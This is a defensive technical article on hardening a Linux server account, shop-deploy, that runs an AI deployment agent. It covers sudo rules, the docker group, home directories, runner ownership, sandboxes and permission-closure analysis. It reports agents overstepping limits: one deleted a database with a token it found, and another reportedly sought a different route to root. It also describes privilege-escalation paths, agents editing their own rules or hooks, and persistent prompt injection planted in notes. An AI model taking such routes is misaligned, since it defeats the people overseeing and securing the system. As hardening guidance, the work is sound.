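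Buildkite foresaw that someone might try to leave the builds directory, so the script rejected blank names, names containing a slash, and the names "." and "..", which refer to the current directory and the one above it. Years later, a security researcher found that these checks were insufficient. The jobs also ran as buildkite-agent, so they could use the sudo rule and change the directories that the names referred to. A job could replace one of those directories with a symbolic link, which redirects to another location. The script would then hand over ownership of system programs even though the three names had passed its checks.

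The engineers then changed the script to resolve the path and stop if the result wasn't the expected location. The researcher pointed out that a job could still create the link after the check but before the script changed ownership. Buildkite concluded that a shell script could hardly solve this, because the standard command for changing ownership has no option to refuse links in the path it receives.

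The eventual fix used the Linux kernel function `openat2`, which can open a directory beneath a trusted one and refuse symbolic links in the same operation. A program that holds the directory open keeps working on that directory, even if a job later renames it or puts a symbolic link in its place. Buildkite had to write its own replacement for the ownership command to use `openat2`.

The flaw affected versions of the product before 6.7.1 and 5.22.5, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-43116*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2023-43116* (2023) rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10, or "high". Buildkite mentions no attack that used it.

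A reviewer who read only the sudo policy would probably have approved this rule. To find the fault, they would have had to open the script and check whether the account controlled anything it relied on. The engineers had checked the text of the arguments but overlooked the directories. For a deployment account, the script is safer if it takes no arguments and works only on files the account can't change. It is safer still to avoid needing root, in this case by having the containers write their files as the right user from the start.

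### Why the docker group is equivalent to root

Docker gives shop-deploy a second way to get root access, which would remain even if the sudo rule were narrower. Docker's background service, called the daemon, runs as root and receives requests through a socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to communicate. Members of the docker group can open that file.

Someone who starts a container can have the Docker daemon share a directory of the host machine with it. Docker explains that this can be the host's root directory, and that the container can then alter the host's files "without any restriction". A member of the docker group can therefore change any file on the machine, including the sudo policy. Docker describes this as a direct consequence of a powerful feature and concludes that only trusted users should control the daemon, so an administrator shouldn't expect an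 update to remove this access.

By default, a program inside a Docker container can't see the host's processes and has only some of root's capabilities, which makes it hard for that program to damage the host. But the person or agent that starts the container chooses its settings, and can share the host's files with it.

Docker's *Rootless mode* describes running the daemon and its containers without root's powers. It relies on a user namespace, a kernel feature that translates user IDs, so that a process can be root inside the namespace and an ordinary user outside it. Each account that uses this mode needs a reserved range of at least 65,536 extra IDs. If shop-deploy ran such a daemon and shared the host's top directory with a container, the container could reach roughly what shop-deploy could already reach, which would still include the home directories.

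Another Docker mode, userns-remap, maps user and group IDs inside containers to different IDs on the host, while the daemon still runs as root. This protects the host from processes inside a container, but it is not a good reason to let an untrusted account control the daemon.

Rootless mode also has practical drawbacks. Network ports below 1024, which web servers normally use, need extra configuration. Limits on a container's memory or processor use work only with systemd and a recent version of the kernel's resource controls. Otherwise, according to Docker, rootless mode ignores the options that set these limits, so a container could run without them. Installing rootless mode does not remove the old daemon, so the administrator has to shut it down separately or at least remove the account from the docker group.

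shop-deploy needs none of this, because its application runs as an ordinary service and its job involves no containers. If the application did run in a container, a root-owned script could restart that one container with fixed settings, and the account could still leave the group.

### shop-deploy's rule before and after

The new rule assumes that the server is called web1 and the application's service shop.service.

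| | Sudo rule |
|---|---|
| Before | `shop-deploy ALL = (root) NOPASSWD: ALL` |
| After | `shop-deploy web1 = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart shop.service` |

The administrator has to delete the old line when adding the new one. If both remain, sudo still permits every command, because the old rule matches whatever the new one doesn't. A rule for a group that includes shop-deploy could have the same effect. The safe way to edit the policy is with `visudo`, which checks for syntax errors that can stop sudo from working.

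The restarted application should also run as an ordinary user. If shop.service ran as root, the account could install any program in /srv/shop and use the permitted restart to run it as root. Root should own the service's definition file for the same reason.

With the new rule, the agent can no longer install a missing system package or repair a file outside /srv/shop. It has to stop and report the problem, so some deployments will wait for a person. Sudo will also refuse `systemctl restart shop` because its arguments don't match the rule, although systemd treats it as the same request as the permitted command. The agent's instructions should therefore contain the exact command, so that a needless refusal doesn't lead it to look for a workaround. The rule does not prevent the agent from restarting the shop at a bad moment or many times in a row.

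The administrator should remove shop-deploy from the docker group at the same time, then end its sessions and restart its runner, because running processes keep their group membership until they exit.

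## What does access to home directories expose?

Narrowing the sudo rule and removing shop-deploy from the docker group would take away its root powers, but the account could still read and change files in every home directory on web1. A home directory holds a user's files and program settings, usually in /home under the account's name. After people have worked on a server for a few years, their home directories contain a lot that affects the security of other machines.

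| Typical contents | What reading can expose | What writing can change |
|---|---|---|
| SSH files | Private keys for other servers, and those servers' names | Which keys can log in as this user |
| Cloud and repository credentials | Whatever those credentials give access to | Which identity the user's tools act under |
| Command history | Addresses, file locations, passwords typed as part of a command | Only the record itself |
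| Shell start-up files | Settings, sometimes including tokens | Commands that run when the user next opens a session |
| Coding agents' settings and memory | Login tokens, and often records of past sessions | What the agent may do, and the instructions it starts with |

### Reading and writing

The harm from reading files in a home directory mostly happens on other systems. A cloud token usually works from any computer, for anyone who has a copy. The PocketOS agent deleted a database using a token it had found in an unrelated file.

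Private SSH keys have better protection than most credentials. According to Panaversity's *Security Hardening & Least Privilege*, a tutorial on running agents on servers, SSH refuses to use a private key that other users can read. The owner therefore usually discovers the exposure at the next login, but the check doesn't stop someone who has already copied the key from using it. A passphrase can also encrypt the key, but keys for unattended scripts usually lack one. Many other tools store tokens as plain text and never check who can read them.

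When an AI agent reads a file, a copy normally leaves the machine. Codex runs on the developer's computer but relies on a model in the cloud, according to OpenAI's David Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Text the agent reads therefore goes to the model and may remain in the session record.

Write access to another user's home directory can give an account that user's permissions. When a user opens a shell, it runs the commands in their start-up file as that user. If the shop-deploy account can edit a developer's start-up file, it can add commands that run as the developer, who may have sudo rights or be able to read a private key that shop-deploy can't.

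An agent that can write to other people's home directories can also do damage by accident. If it can't find a program, it might add a line to the wrong person's start-up file and break that person's next session. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises treating writes to start-up files and shared directories as sensitive, because other tools or users may later run their contents outside the agent's sandbox.

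The home directory normally also holds the list of public keys that can be used to log in as its owner. By default, an OpenSSH server ignores this list if other users can write to it or to the directories above it. This stops another account from gaining access simply by adding a key, but it also stops the owner from logging in with their own key. An administrator who doesn't see that the permissions are the cause may turn the check off.

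Home directories can also expose the settings and notes of coding agents. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks writes to most of the agent's own settings in the home directory. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. The block applies only to sandboxed commands, so another account with write access to the directory could still change the settings. It could also add text to the notes an agent loads at the start of each session, which would be a lasting prompt injection.

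### How an account gets access to other people's homes

Accounts often have access to other users' home directories by default, without anyone having decided to grant it. Administrators usually write a directory's mode as three digits, for the owner, the group and everyone else. A 7 means read, write and search permission, a 5 means read and search, and a 0 means none. Ubuntu traditionally created home directories with mode 755, which lets every account on the machine look inside. Murray (2021), in *Private home directories for Ubuntu 21.04*, explains that the early developers had in mind families sharing a computer and universities where people wanted to collaborate.

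Ubuntu 21.04 changed the default home directory mode to 750, but only for new installations and for users created after an upgrade. Home directories on an older server keep their old mode until someone changes it. According to the Launchpad bug report *pam-mkhomedir does not honor private home directories*, Ubuntu 21.10 still used 755 when a separate component created a new user's home directory at first login. Organizations that manage their accounts in a central directory often rely on that component.

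Mode 755 on a home directory mostly exposes scripts and configuration files in which someone put a password without thinking about who could read it. The mode doesn't let other users change anything, and each file's own mode still applies.

Shared groups can also expose home directories. On Ubuntu, each user normally has their own group, so the group permissions in mode 750 give nobody else access. But if an administrator has assigned every home directory to one staff group, any account in that group can read them all. An administrator might add a deployment account to the group just to give it access to one shared folder.

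An agent that runs under a person's own account, as coding agents on laptops normally do, can read that person's home directory. For its Windows sandbox, OpenAI instead created separate users to run Codex's commands. Windows doesn't let one user read another's profile directory, its equivalent of a home directory, so many ordinary file reads would have failed. Wiesen says the setup program therefore gives the sandbox users read access to the real user's profile. That access may suit a developer who wants help with their own files, but a deployment account doesn't need to read anyone's home directory.

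Some organizations keep home directories on a file server and mount them on every machine. A token that a developer saves in their home directory is then accessible from all of those machines. An account that can edit the developer's start-up file on a test server can also affect their next login to a production server.

Backup jobs have a better reason for wide access. A note on a change to the backup program borgmatic warns against hiding home directories from the program, since people often want to back up /home and the job probably needs root's SSH keys to reach the backup server. The job should have its own account, because running it under the agent's deployment account would let the agent read the same files. The backups contain copies of the credentials, so they need equally strict permissions.

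### Closing the access

An agent's account should have its own home with almost nothing in it. Panaversity recommends a dedicated account and mode 600 for files with secrets, which lets only their owner read or write them. That keeps other accounts out, but the agent is the owner and can still read everything there. The tutorial also removes the account's login shell, which shop-deploy needs for SSH. Its home could contain little more than the list of keys that may log in. (Keeping the runner's files there causes a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

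The other home directories need restrictive modes such as 700, which keeps ordinary accounts other than the owner's from reaching anything inside, whatever the modes of the files. This can break programs that relied on the open directory. Murray gives the example of a virtual machine that runs under one account but has its disk image in another user's home.

An access control list adds permissions for named users to the usual ones for owner, group and others. If an entry gives a virtual machine's account read and search permission on a home directory, that account can list the names there and open any file inside whose own mode allows it. A program that already knows the file's path needs only search permission on the directory. It is often simpler to move the file to a shared location such as /srv and leave the home directory closed.

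The systemd setting ProtectHome can hide home directories from a service, even if the service's account could otherwise read them. It covers /home, /root and /run/user, which holds users' temporary files.

| Value | What the service finds in those directories |
|---|---|
| `true` | Nothing, and it cannot open them |
| `read-only` | The usual files, which it can read but not change |
| `tmpfs` | Empty directories, in which the administrator can make chosen ones visible |

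The systemd manual that Arch Linux distributes recommends ProtectHome for all long-running services that don't need users' private data. ArchWiki rates the `tmpfs` value as highly effective, with a medium risk of breaking something, and calls `read-only` ideal for backups. For a deployment account, `read-only` is a poor choice because it leaves every credential readable.

ProtectHome does not protect homes in other locations. With `read-only`, a file system mounted later can remain writable, which matters for network homes that are mounted only when their owner logs in. A process with enough root privileges can also undo the setting, so Arch Linux recommends combining it with a restriction that stops the service from mounting or unmounting file systems.

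The setting also applies only to services. Using it in shop.service would keep the web application out of the home directories, which is worthwhile, but it wouldn't affect the agent's SSH session, which starts separately. So the directory modes have to protect the homes from the agent.

Some jobs need a credential, but operators can supply one without leaving it in a home directory. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. This works when the secret is needed only for setup, such as downloading a private package.

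If the agent's commands need a secret, Claude Code can give them a placeholder. A proxy, a program that relays network requests, replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to approved addresses. The commands never receive the secret, although they can still do anything it permits at those addresses. Anthropic warns that if the pattern used to find a secret in a file matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default. Blocking access to the file is safer if the job doesn't need it.

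### What coding-agent sandboxes can read by default

By default, the sandboxes in both products restrict writing much more than reading, so they may not stop an agent from reading other people's files.

| | Codex on a local machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Where commands can read | "Almost anywhere" | The whole computer, except certain directories |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and temporary directories | The working directory and a temporary directory |
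| Network access | Off | Only to approved addresses |

The Codex column combines Wiesen's description with OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The Claude Code column describes its sandbox when turned on. Anthropic says that default access includes credential files and that the tool has no built-in list of credentials to block.

The network limits make this broad read access less dangerous. Anthropic gives the example that, without them, a compromised agent could steal SSH keys. shop-deploy has unrestricted outbound access, so it would lack that protection unless the agent's sandbox provided it.

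Both products allow stricter settings. A Codex permission profile can block reads of a directory such as `~/.ssh`, or of everything outside the workspace except the files that common tools need. Claude Code can block individual files or prevent its commands from reading home directories outside the working directory. However, its sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in file-reading tool follows separate permission rules, and hooks run with the user's full access.

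If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code also runs commands without it by default. An administrator who relies on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes Claude Code exit instead.

A sandbox can only restrict the permissions an account already has. If shop-deploy had no access to other people's home directories, the agent couldn't read them even with the sandbox off. With the account's current permissions, the agent could read them under either product's default settings.

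### Why exposed credentials have to be replaced

Removing an agent's access to a home directory stops further reading, but any key or token the agent has already read still works. Copies may exist in session records, in backups, in files the agent created, or with the company that runs the model. Linux doesn't normally record which account read which file, so a reviewer usually can't establish that the agent never opened a particular file.

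Panaversity applies similar reasoning to keys committed to a code repository by mistake. Deleting the file from the repository's history isn't enough, because someone may already have copied it, so the owner should treat the keys as compromised. The risk is lower for a home directory on a server, since far fewer people can see it than a public repository, but the owner also can't recall copies made from it.

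The tutorial's procedure is to store the new key, restart the program that uses it and then revoke the old key with the service that issued it. This avoids an interruption, but the old key works until the last step. If there are signs of misuse, revoking the old key first is better, despite the interruption. For an SSH key, revoking means removing the public key from every server that accepts it, because any copy of the private key would still work after the original was deleted from web1.

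Replacing every credential on a busy server is a lot of work, and the owners may object that nobody has misused any of them. Without evidence of misuse, it is reasonable to start with credentials that have broad permissions and no expiry date, such as a cloud administrator's token or an SSH key without a passphrase, and leave keys with strong passphrases for later. The issuing service's logs may reveal suspicious use, but someone may have a copy of a credential even if the logs show none.

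On web1, the administrator should first narrow sudo and remove shop-deploy from the docker group, because root can ignore the modes on home directories. The administrator should then remove the group membership or access-list entries that open the homes, including any default entries that new files inherit, and set each home to 700. New credentials should be issued only after these changes, because shop-deploy could read any that their owners stored in open homes.

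shop-deploy could also write to these directories, so each owner should check their start-up files, their list of accepted SSH keys and their coding agent's settings for changes they didn't make. The administrator should revoke shop-deploy's own hosting token in the hosting company's records as well as deleting it from web1.

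## What changes when an account can modify its own runner?

Even after an administrator blocks shop-deploy from every other home directory on web1, the account can still write to its own, which contains its runner. Whoever set up the machine unpacked the runner there, so shop-deploy owns all of the runner's files. Each time the machine starts, root runs one of these files, a short script that creates the runner's working directories. Anything shop-deploy adds to the script will run as root at the next start. The account therefore effectively has root access, and narrowing the sudo rule would not change that.

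Root must own the script and every directory above it, so the script has to move out of the account's home. The shop-deploy account controls the directories there and could replace the script even if root owned it. The rest of the runner never executes as root, but it holds the agent's limits and the records of its work, so write access to those files also matters.

### The parts of a runner

Most runners have the following parts, though some products keep several of them in one file.

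| Part | What it does | Who should own it | What could happen if the agent's account can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program files | Start the agent and apply its rules | root | A different program applies the rules, or none does |
| Configuration | Sets where jobs come from and where they run | root | The runner takes jobs from another source |
| Hooks | Run commands at set moments, such as the start of a job | root | A check disappears, or a new command runs in every later job |
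| Environment file | Supplies settings and often credentials | root | The runner connects to a different address or stops logging |
| Service definition | Sets which program the service manager starts, and under which account | root | The runner starts as root |
| Tool-permission settings | List what the agent may do, and what needs approval | root | The agent no longer needs approval |
| Logs | Record jobs, commands and errors | A separate logging account | The record has gaps or errors that nobody can detect |

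Root usually owns the definitions of system services already, because Linux keeps them in system directories. But a root-owned definition can name a script or an environment file in the account's home directory, as the one on web1 does, so a reviewer has to check who owns every path the definition mentions.

The agent's account also shouldn't be able to read the environment file, since the file may contain the credential the runner uses to collect its jobs. Even if the file is restricted, the agent is a child process and inherits the runner's environment variables, so it can read the credential unless the runner removes it before starting the agent.

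Tool-permission settings are the part of the runner most specific to AI agents. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so a misleading release note can't cancel a rule just by convincing the model. But Claude Code reads some of its rules from the home directory of the account it runs under. Anthropic says it also reloads most settings when their files change, so if the agent edits the rules, the change can take effect in the same session.

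Claude Code has some protection against such edits. It does not automatically approve writes to certain protected paths, Anthropic says, except in some sessions running in the mode that skips approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a project's own settings files cannot turn on that mode, but the settings file in the user's home directory still can. These checks apply to the agent's tools, whereas an installation script from a new release runs as an ordinary process. Unless a sandbox confines the script, the kernel will let it change any file that shop-deploy owns.

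### Why limits and records have to be independent

A rule that an account can edit is not much stronger than an instruction. Suppose an agent runs under the shop-deploy account on web1, and the tool-permission settings forbid the agent from accessing the database. If root owns the settings, the agent has to stop and ask someone to change them. If shop-deploy owns them, anything running under that account can change the rule, including an agent that has concluded, perhaps sincerely, that the rule is a mistake left over from an earlier set-up.

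If an agent's account can edit a log, an investigator who finds no errors in it after a failed deployment can't tell whether no errors occurred or something removed the entries. An agent might remove entries without trying to hide them. For example, if it runs out of disk space, it might delete old logs because they are large and the application doesn't need them.

Write access to the runner also lets a change outlast the job that made it. Normally, an agent that misunderstands one deployment starts the next with a new session and new instructions. But if it added a hook to the runner, that hook remains and runs again. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, the hook may run outside the sandbox that confined the first session. An instruction planted in March's release notes could therefore affect a deployment in June, long after someone had deleted the notes. Anyone investigating the June deployment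 would probably start with June's release and find nothing wrong with it.

Even if a runner is well protected, a job can influence a later one without changing the runner, by leaving behind a file that the later job trusts. GitHub's *Self-Hosted Runners* covers Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents as jobs. Its runner empties one temporary directory between jobs, but files in /tmp, the machine's general temporary directory, can remain.

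### How an account comes to own its runner

People often install a runner while logged in as the account that will use it, and installers can encourage this. The install script for Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, uses sudo by default to put the program in a system directory, according to GitHub. Another option installs the program in the account's home directory without sudo. Installing it there is better than giving the account sudo permanently, but the account then owns the program that applies its rules.

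An administrator can avoid both problems by installing the program as root and allowing the agent's account only to run it. CloudBees' *Agent security recommendations* describes very little risk in installing the company's deployment agents as root, but critical risks in running them as root. These agents are ordinary programs that carry out jobs for a central server.

The runner can also end up under an account that was already too powerful. A blog post by mmeyer2k, apparently written by an AI assistant that helped with the work, describes a GitHub runner that was about to run under its owner's usual account, which had passwordless sudo. The original plan was just to run the start script, but the owner created a separate account for the runner instead. The story is unconfirmed but plausible, because a start script normally runs as the user who launches it.

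Automatic updates can also give an agent write access to its own runner. GitHub's self-hosted runner takes jobs from GitHub and runs them on a customer's own machine. By default, it updates itself when it receives a job, or within a week of a new release if it receives none, according to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*. To replace its own files, the runner needs write access to them. If the agent uses the same account as the runner, it gets that access too.

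People ask agents to repair their own set-up. When a path changes and a hook fails, the agent is already logged in and can read the error message. Fixing the hook may take it a minute, whereas a colleague with root access might not be free until the afternoon. The request is reasonable, but the agent needs write access to the hook, and the account usually keeps that access afterwards.

### Moving the runner out of the account's control

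On web1, the administrator can move the program, hooks and rules to a directory such as /opt/runner, where root owns everything and shop-deploy can read and execute the files but not change them. The agent then needs a separate working directory for temporary files, which contains no part of the runner.

Even if another user owns the runner's files, an agent running as shop-deploy could stop a runner that also runs as shop-deploy, because Linux normally lets a process stop another with the same user ID. The agent could also read any credential file that the runner has to read. A second account for the runner, such as shop-runner, prevents both. The service manager starts the runner as shop-runner, and a root-owned mechanism lets the runner start jobs only as shop-deploy. CloudBees recommends a similar separation between its server and its agents. It warns that if both use one account, the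 agent can read the server's passkey and change its database configuration, which CloudBees considers equivalent to running the agent as root.

None of this works while the agent's account has a root-equivalent permission. In May 2026, GitHub still required sudo for Agentic Workflows. By October, the default firewall no longer needed it, and neither did Copilot's installer if the customer chose the right option. But GitHub says the runner's user normally still has to belong to the docker group, which is also root-equivalent, so removing the sudo rule alone would not protect a root-owned runner.

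Some products also need to write to their own configuration. A CloudBees agent's account, for example, must have write access to the agent's configuration and log directories. Claude Code stores its login and other changing data alongside its settings in the home directory, so making everything there read-only would probably break it. The administrator can instead keep the rules separate from the changing data. On Linux, Claude Code reads an administrator's settings from /etc/claude-code, and user and project settings cannot override them. However, Claude Code combines permission rules from different files, so the account could still add its own. One setting makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user and project files, and another blocks hooks from those files.

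The administrator's file in /etc/claude-code has to be a real copy, because a link to a file in the user's personal folder would let any program running as the user, including Claude Code, rewrite its contents. *Claude Code*, by kevindebenedetti, describes installing the administrator's file as a root-owned copy and ordinary settings as links to a personal folder.

An organization can also have Anthropic's servers deliver these settings. Anthropic calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a user can bypass it without administrator rights on a computer that the organization doesn't manage. A file that the operating system protects is stronger. If an organization uses both, Claude Code by default ignores most of the file when the servers deliver even one policy setting, so the administrator should check which source is active on web1.

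Once root owns the program, updates must come from a person or a separate update job. A reviewer can read the release notes, verify the publisher's checksum and try the new version on a test machine before installing it. This takes regular work. According to GitHub, a customer who turns off automatic updates for its runner has 30 days to install each new release before GitHub stops sending jobs to the runner. If a release fixes a critical security flaw, GitHub sends no jobs until the customer installs it. An administrator who can't keep to such a schedule may be safer with automatic updates, provided they run under a different account from the agent's.

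Logs should be copied off the machine as the runner writes them. Claude Code deletes its session files after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic, and a user can shorten this to a day or disable the files. A forwarding program running under another account can send each entry to a separate log server, using a credential that allows adding entries but not changing or deleting them. An alert should go out if entries stop arriving during a job.

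An altered runner may send false records to the log server, which will store them just as it stores true ones. The machine's own records of SSH logins and sudo commands are therefore worth forwarding too, since the runner doesn't write them. Session logs can also contain passwords or tokens that the agent read, so the log server needs strict permissions of its own.

The administrator should also keep a reference copy of the runner's configuration in a repository that shop-deploy can't write to, and have another account compare the installed files with it after each deployment. The comparison should include owners, permissions, links and new files, because changes to these can matter even if the text of the original files is the same. Anthropic likewise advises users to review all writable paths after an unattended run. On Linux, Anthropic's separate sandbox program makes its list of protected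 project files at launch, so it does not protect configuration files in a repository that the agent creates later.

A comparison can find a lasting change, but it misses one that a job makes and then reverses. Claude Code can run a hook whenever a settings file changes, which helps record short-lived edits. Anthropic notes, however, that such a hook can't block a change to the administrator's policy.

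The reference copy also lets the agent help with repairs safely. The agent can propose a change to the hook, and a person can review it and install it as root. This takes longer than letting the agent edit the hook directly, but shop-deploy never needs write access to the hook.

### Machines that run one job

Another way to stop changes from persisting is to give each job a new machine and destroy it afterwards. GitHub does this for most of the machines it hosts, giving each job a new virtual machine, according to its *Supported runners and hardware resources*. Charmhub's *How to comply with security requirements* describes software that does the same for runners that customers host. Equinor, an energy company, also prefers environments that do not persist, according to its internal guideline *GitHub Actions and Self-Hosted Runners*.

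Customers who host their own runners can register one as "ephemeral", and GitHub then assigns it a single job and removes the registration. GitHub leaves erasing the machine to the customer's own automation. If that automation only registers a new runner on the same disk, any changes from the last job are still there. Destroying the machine without an ephemeral registration can also go wrong, because GitHub can't always guarantee that it won't assign another job to a permanent runner that is shutting down.

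Deleting the machine also deletes its logs unless they have been copied elsewhere. GitHub recommends setting up external log storage before using automatically created ephemeral runners in production.

GitHub gives every job passwordless sudo on its Linux and macOS virtual machines, with good reason. An administrator restricts root on web1 to protect other users' files, other services and later jobs, but a new virtual machine for one job has none of these. Build and test jobs often need system packages that nobody could have listed in advance, so a narrow sudo rule would make some of them fail, and an agent might then look for a workaround. If an agent breaks the operating system on a single-use machine, the next job still starts with a working one. For building and testing, root access on such a machine is probably safer than an imperfect sudo rule on a permanent one.

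The argument depends on how well the machine is separated from everything around it. GitHub's smallest runners are containers on a shared virtual machine, and GitHub runs them in an unprivileged mode that prevents them from mounting file systems or running Docker. Anthropic is also more cautious about root. It says Claude Code won't start as root on Linux or macOS with the option that skips approval prompts, so anyone using that option has to run it under an ordinary account, even inside a container or virtual machine. An account with passwordless sudo would presumably pass this check, since it isn't root when it starts the program.

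Destroying the machine also doesn't limit or revoke the credentials that the job used. The token in the PocketOS incident would have worked from a single-use machine, and a copy of it would have kept working after the machine was destroyed. GitHub points out that files a job creates in its home directory can include credentials from a login. It also warns against giving jobs a person's SSH key, which can open every repository that the person can reach. It recommends deploy keys, which are SSH keys for a single repository.

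It is better still to keep the real credential off the machine. Anthropic's cloud sessions do this with a proxy, much as Claude Code does when it gives commands a placeholder credential. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the cloud proxy also checks the requested operation before adding the real GitHub token, for example that a push goes only to the permitted branch. Even root inside the sandbox can then use the token only for requests the proxy allows.

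Network access needs a limit outside the machine too, because root can change the machine's own firewall. A single-use machine on a company's internal network may be able to reach databases and administration pages that the job doesn't need. Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends restricting the runner's network access and keeping sensitive data off its machine, in addition to destroying the environment after each job.

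Cloud roles are easier to overlook. A cloud provider can attach a role to a virtual machine, which lets programs on it use the role's permissions without a stored token. If every new machine starts with a role that can delete storage, so can every job, and the damage remains after the machine is gone. The role therefore needs the same scrutiny as a permanent account's permissions.

web1 can't be a single-use machine, because it serves the shop's customers all the time. But the runner could move to one, and the agent could connect from there to web1 as shop-deploy for each deployment. The account would then have no runner on web1 to modify. Whatever ran as root on the single-use machine could still use the SSH access to web1 during the job, so shop-deploy would need the same narrow permissions there as before.

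## Why can several permissions add up to control of the whole machine?

Moving the runner's files out of shop-deploy's control closes one path to root on web1, but the account has three others. An administrator who carefully works through the permissions one at a time could still leave the whole machine exposed. The administrator needs a way to list the account's effective permissions that doesn't depend on someone happening to notice each path.

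### Working out effective permissions

An account's effective permissions are the closure of its granted ones, meaning those permissions plus any others they can be used to obtain. To compute the closure, a reviewer lists the granted permissions and writes rules of the form "whoever has A and B can obtain C". When the list contains everything a rule requires, the reviewer adds the result to the list. Each addition may satisfy other rules, so the reviewer repeats the check until a full pass adds nothing.

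*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this for AI systems. The starting list is C₀ = A, and each later list Cᵢ₊₁ consists of Cᵢ plus the results of every rule whose conditions are all in Cᵢ. Items are never removed and only finitely many can be added, so the process must eventually stop. The reviewer can apply the rules in any order and reach the same final list.

Security researchers have used the idea for decades. *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security* (Baldwin, 1987) describes a Unix tool that worked out which privileges each user could obtain, directly or indirectly. It simulated the machine from power-up to shutdown and checked at each step who could alter the files that controlled what ran next. It then compared the results with a table of the privileges each user was supposed to have.

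The tool almost always found a problem the first time Baldwin ran it on one of MIT's computers. Even on a system with security-conscious staff, serious new holes appeared about twice a month, and most holes gave every user root's powers. The holes came from wrongly set permissions rather than software bugs, and people often made these mistakes while trying to share information with colleagues.

Applying the rules to shop-deploy requires some facts about web1 as well as the six permissions, such as that root runs one of the runner's scripts at start-up. The example also assumes that an administrator has a home directory on web1 and logs in there, that other people's home directories contain credentials for other servers, and that root has a key for the server that stores web1's backups.

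| Round | What the account can obtain | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The six granted permissions | |
| 1 | Root on web1 | Passwordless sudo for all commands |
| 1 | The identity of each user with a home directory, including the administrator | Write access to the home, and a login by its owner |
| 1 | Credentials stored in the homes | Read access to the homes |
| 1 | Control of the hosting account | The hosting token and outbound network access |
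| 2 | Every file, account and log on web1 | Root |
| 2 | Other servers and repositories | The stored credentials and outbound network access |
| 3 | The backup server | Root's key and outbound network access |
| 4 | Nothing new | |

None of the six permissions refers to the backup server, and a reviewer who stopped after one round would have missed it. The reviewer should also record which items led to each result, to show what to remove. Spera (2026) proves in *Capability Safety as Datalog* that this kind of closure is equivalent to a program in a simple form of Datalog, a database language of if-then rules. Database researchers already have methods for recording the facts behind each result and for updating only the results that a change affects. A reviewer can do this work on paper for one account, but an organization with hundreds of machines would need software.

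### Four routes to root

The table lists root once, through sudo, but three of the other permissions also lead there.

| Granted permission | What completes the route | When the account could have root's powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passwordless sudo | Nothing more | Immediately |
| 2. Write access to an administrator's home | The administrator logs in and uses sudo | After the administrator next does so |
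| 3. Ownership of the runner's files | Root runs one of them | When the machine next starts |
| 4. Membership of the docker group | Docker's daemon runs as root | Immediately |

Each of the four permissions is enough to reach root on its own, so removing any three still leaves a way in. Someone who reaches root through the remaining permission can also restore the other three. *Evolving Harden-Runner's disable-sudo Policy for Improved Runner Security* (Sharma, 2025) describes a real case, CVE-2025-32955, in which a setting removed sudo from automated jobs but left in place a container permission that could undo the change. The replacement setting removes both.

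Removing only the sudo rule would still prevent some accidents. An agent that routinely retries failed commands with sudo would get an error and might stop there. The two slower routes also depend on someone else's actions. But an agent may try another route within the same task, as Codex reportedly did, so an administrator shouldn't treat a partial clean-up as a limit on what the account can do.

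Finding the smallest sets of permissions that lead to a forbidden result helps an administrator decide what to remove. Spera calls these minimal unsafe sets. The administrator has to break every set, either by removing a permission or by changing the fact that completes the route. For root on web1, each of the four permissions in the table is a set by itself. For the hosting account, the set is the token and outbound network access. Blocking that access would stop the agent from using the token on web1, but removing the token is still better because a copy would work from elsewhere.

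A reviewer can quickly check whether an unsafe set is minimal, even with many permissions. The reviewer computes the closure of the whole set, then computes it again with each member left out in turn. The set is minimal if the whole set leads to the forbidden result and none of the reduced sets does. Spera classifies this problem as computationally hard, but that appears to be a mistake. Finding all the minimal sets can still be slow, because there may be a huge number of them.

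The hosting token may provide a fifth route to root, because some hosting companies let a customer reset a server's root password or start the server from a different disk. The reviewer should check what the company's interface allows and add a rule for it.

Even after the administrator closes all of these routes, shop-deploy's effective permissions will exceed its granted ones. The application runs whatever code the account installs, so the account can indirectly do anything the application's user can, such as read the shop's database. Shop-deploy must be able to install code to do its job, so the administrator can't remove this indirect access by changing the account's permissions, and can only limit what the application's user can reach.

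### Leaks that don't require root

An account can do serious harm without root. Suppose one account can read everyone's home directory but has no network access, and another can connect to any address but can't read the home directories. If someone merges the two to simplify maintenance, the merged account can send private files to an outsider, which neither original account could do.

Spera proves that merging two safe accounts can create an unsafe one whenever a rule has more than one condition. In the smallest example, a rule gives a forbidden result to any account that holds both of two permissions. If every rule had a single condition, the merged account could obtain only what one of the original accounts already could. The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have long known about such combinations. But it means that someone can approve each permission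 correctly on its own and still create an unsafe account. Nicolas Blank, a consultant quoted by the trade publication IT-Online, makes the same point about agents, whose permissions may allow combinations "never considered when each permission was approved separately".

Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks to estimate how common such dependencies are. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several things at once. These were dependencies between tools in ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how many accounts can leak data. An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, and Spera has not yet completed a planned replication on two other benchmarks.

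Private data and an outward channel make a leak possible, and prompt injection can cause an agent to carry it out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this combination. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta writes, an agent should have "no more than two" of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
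- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context, which is the text it is working from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the operator must have another reliable way to check them.

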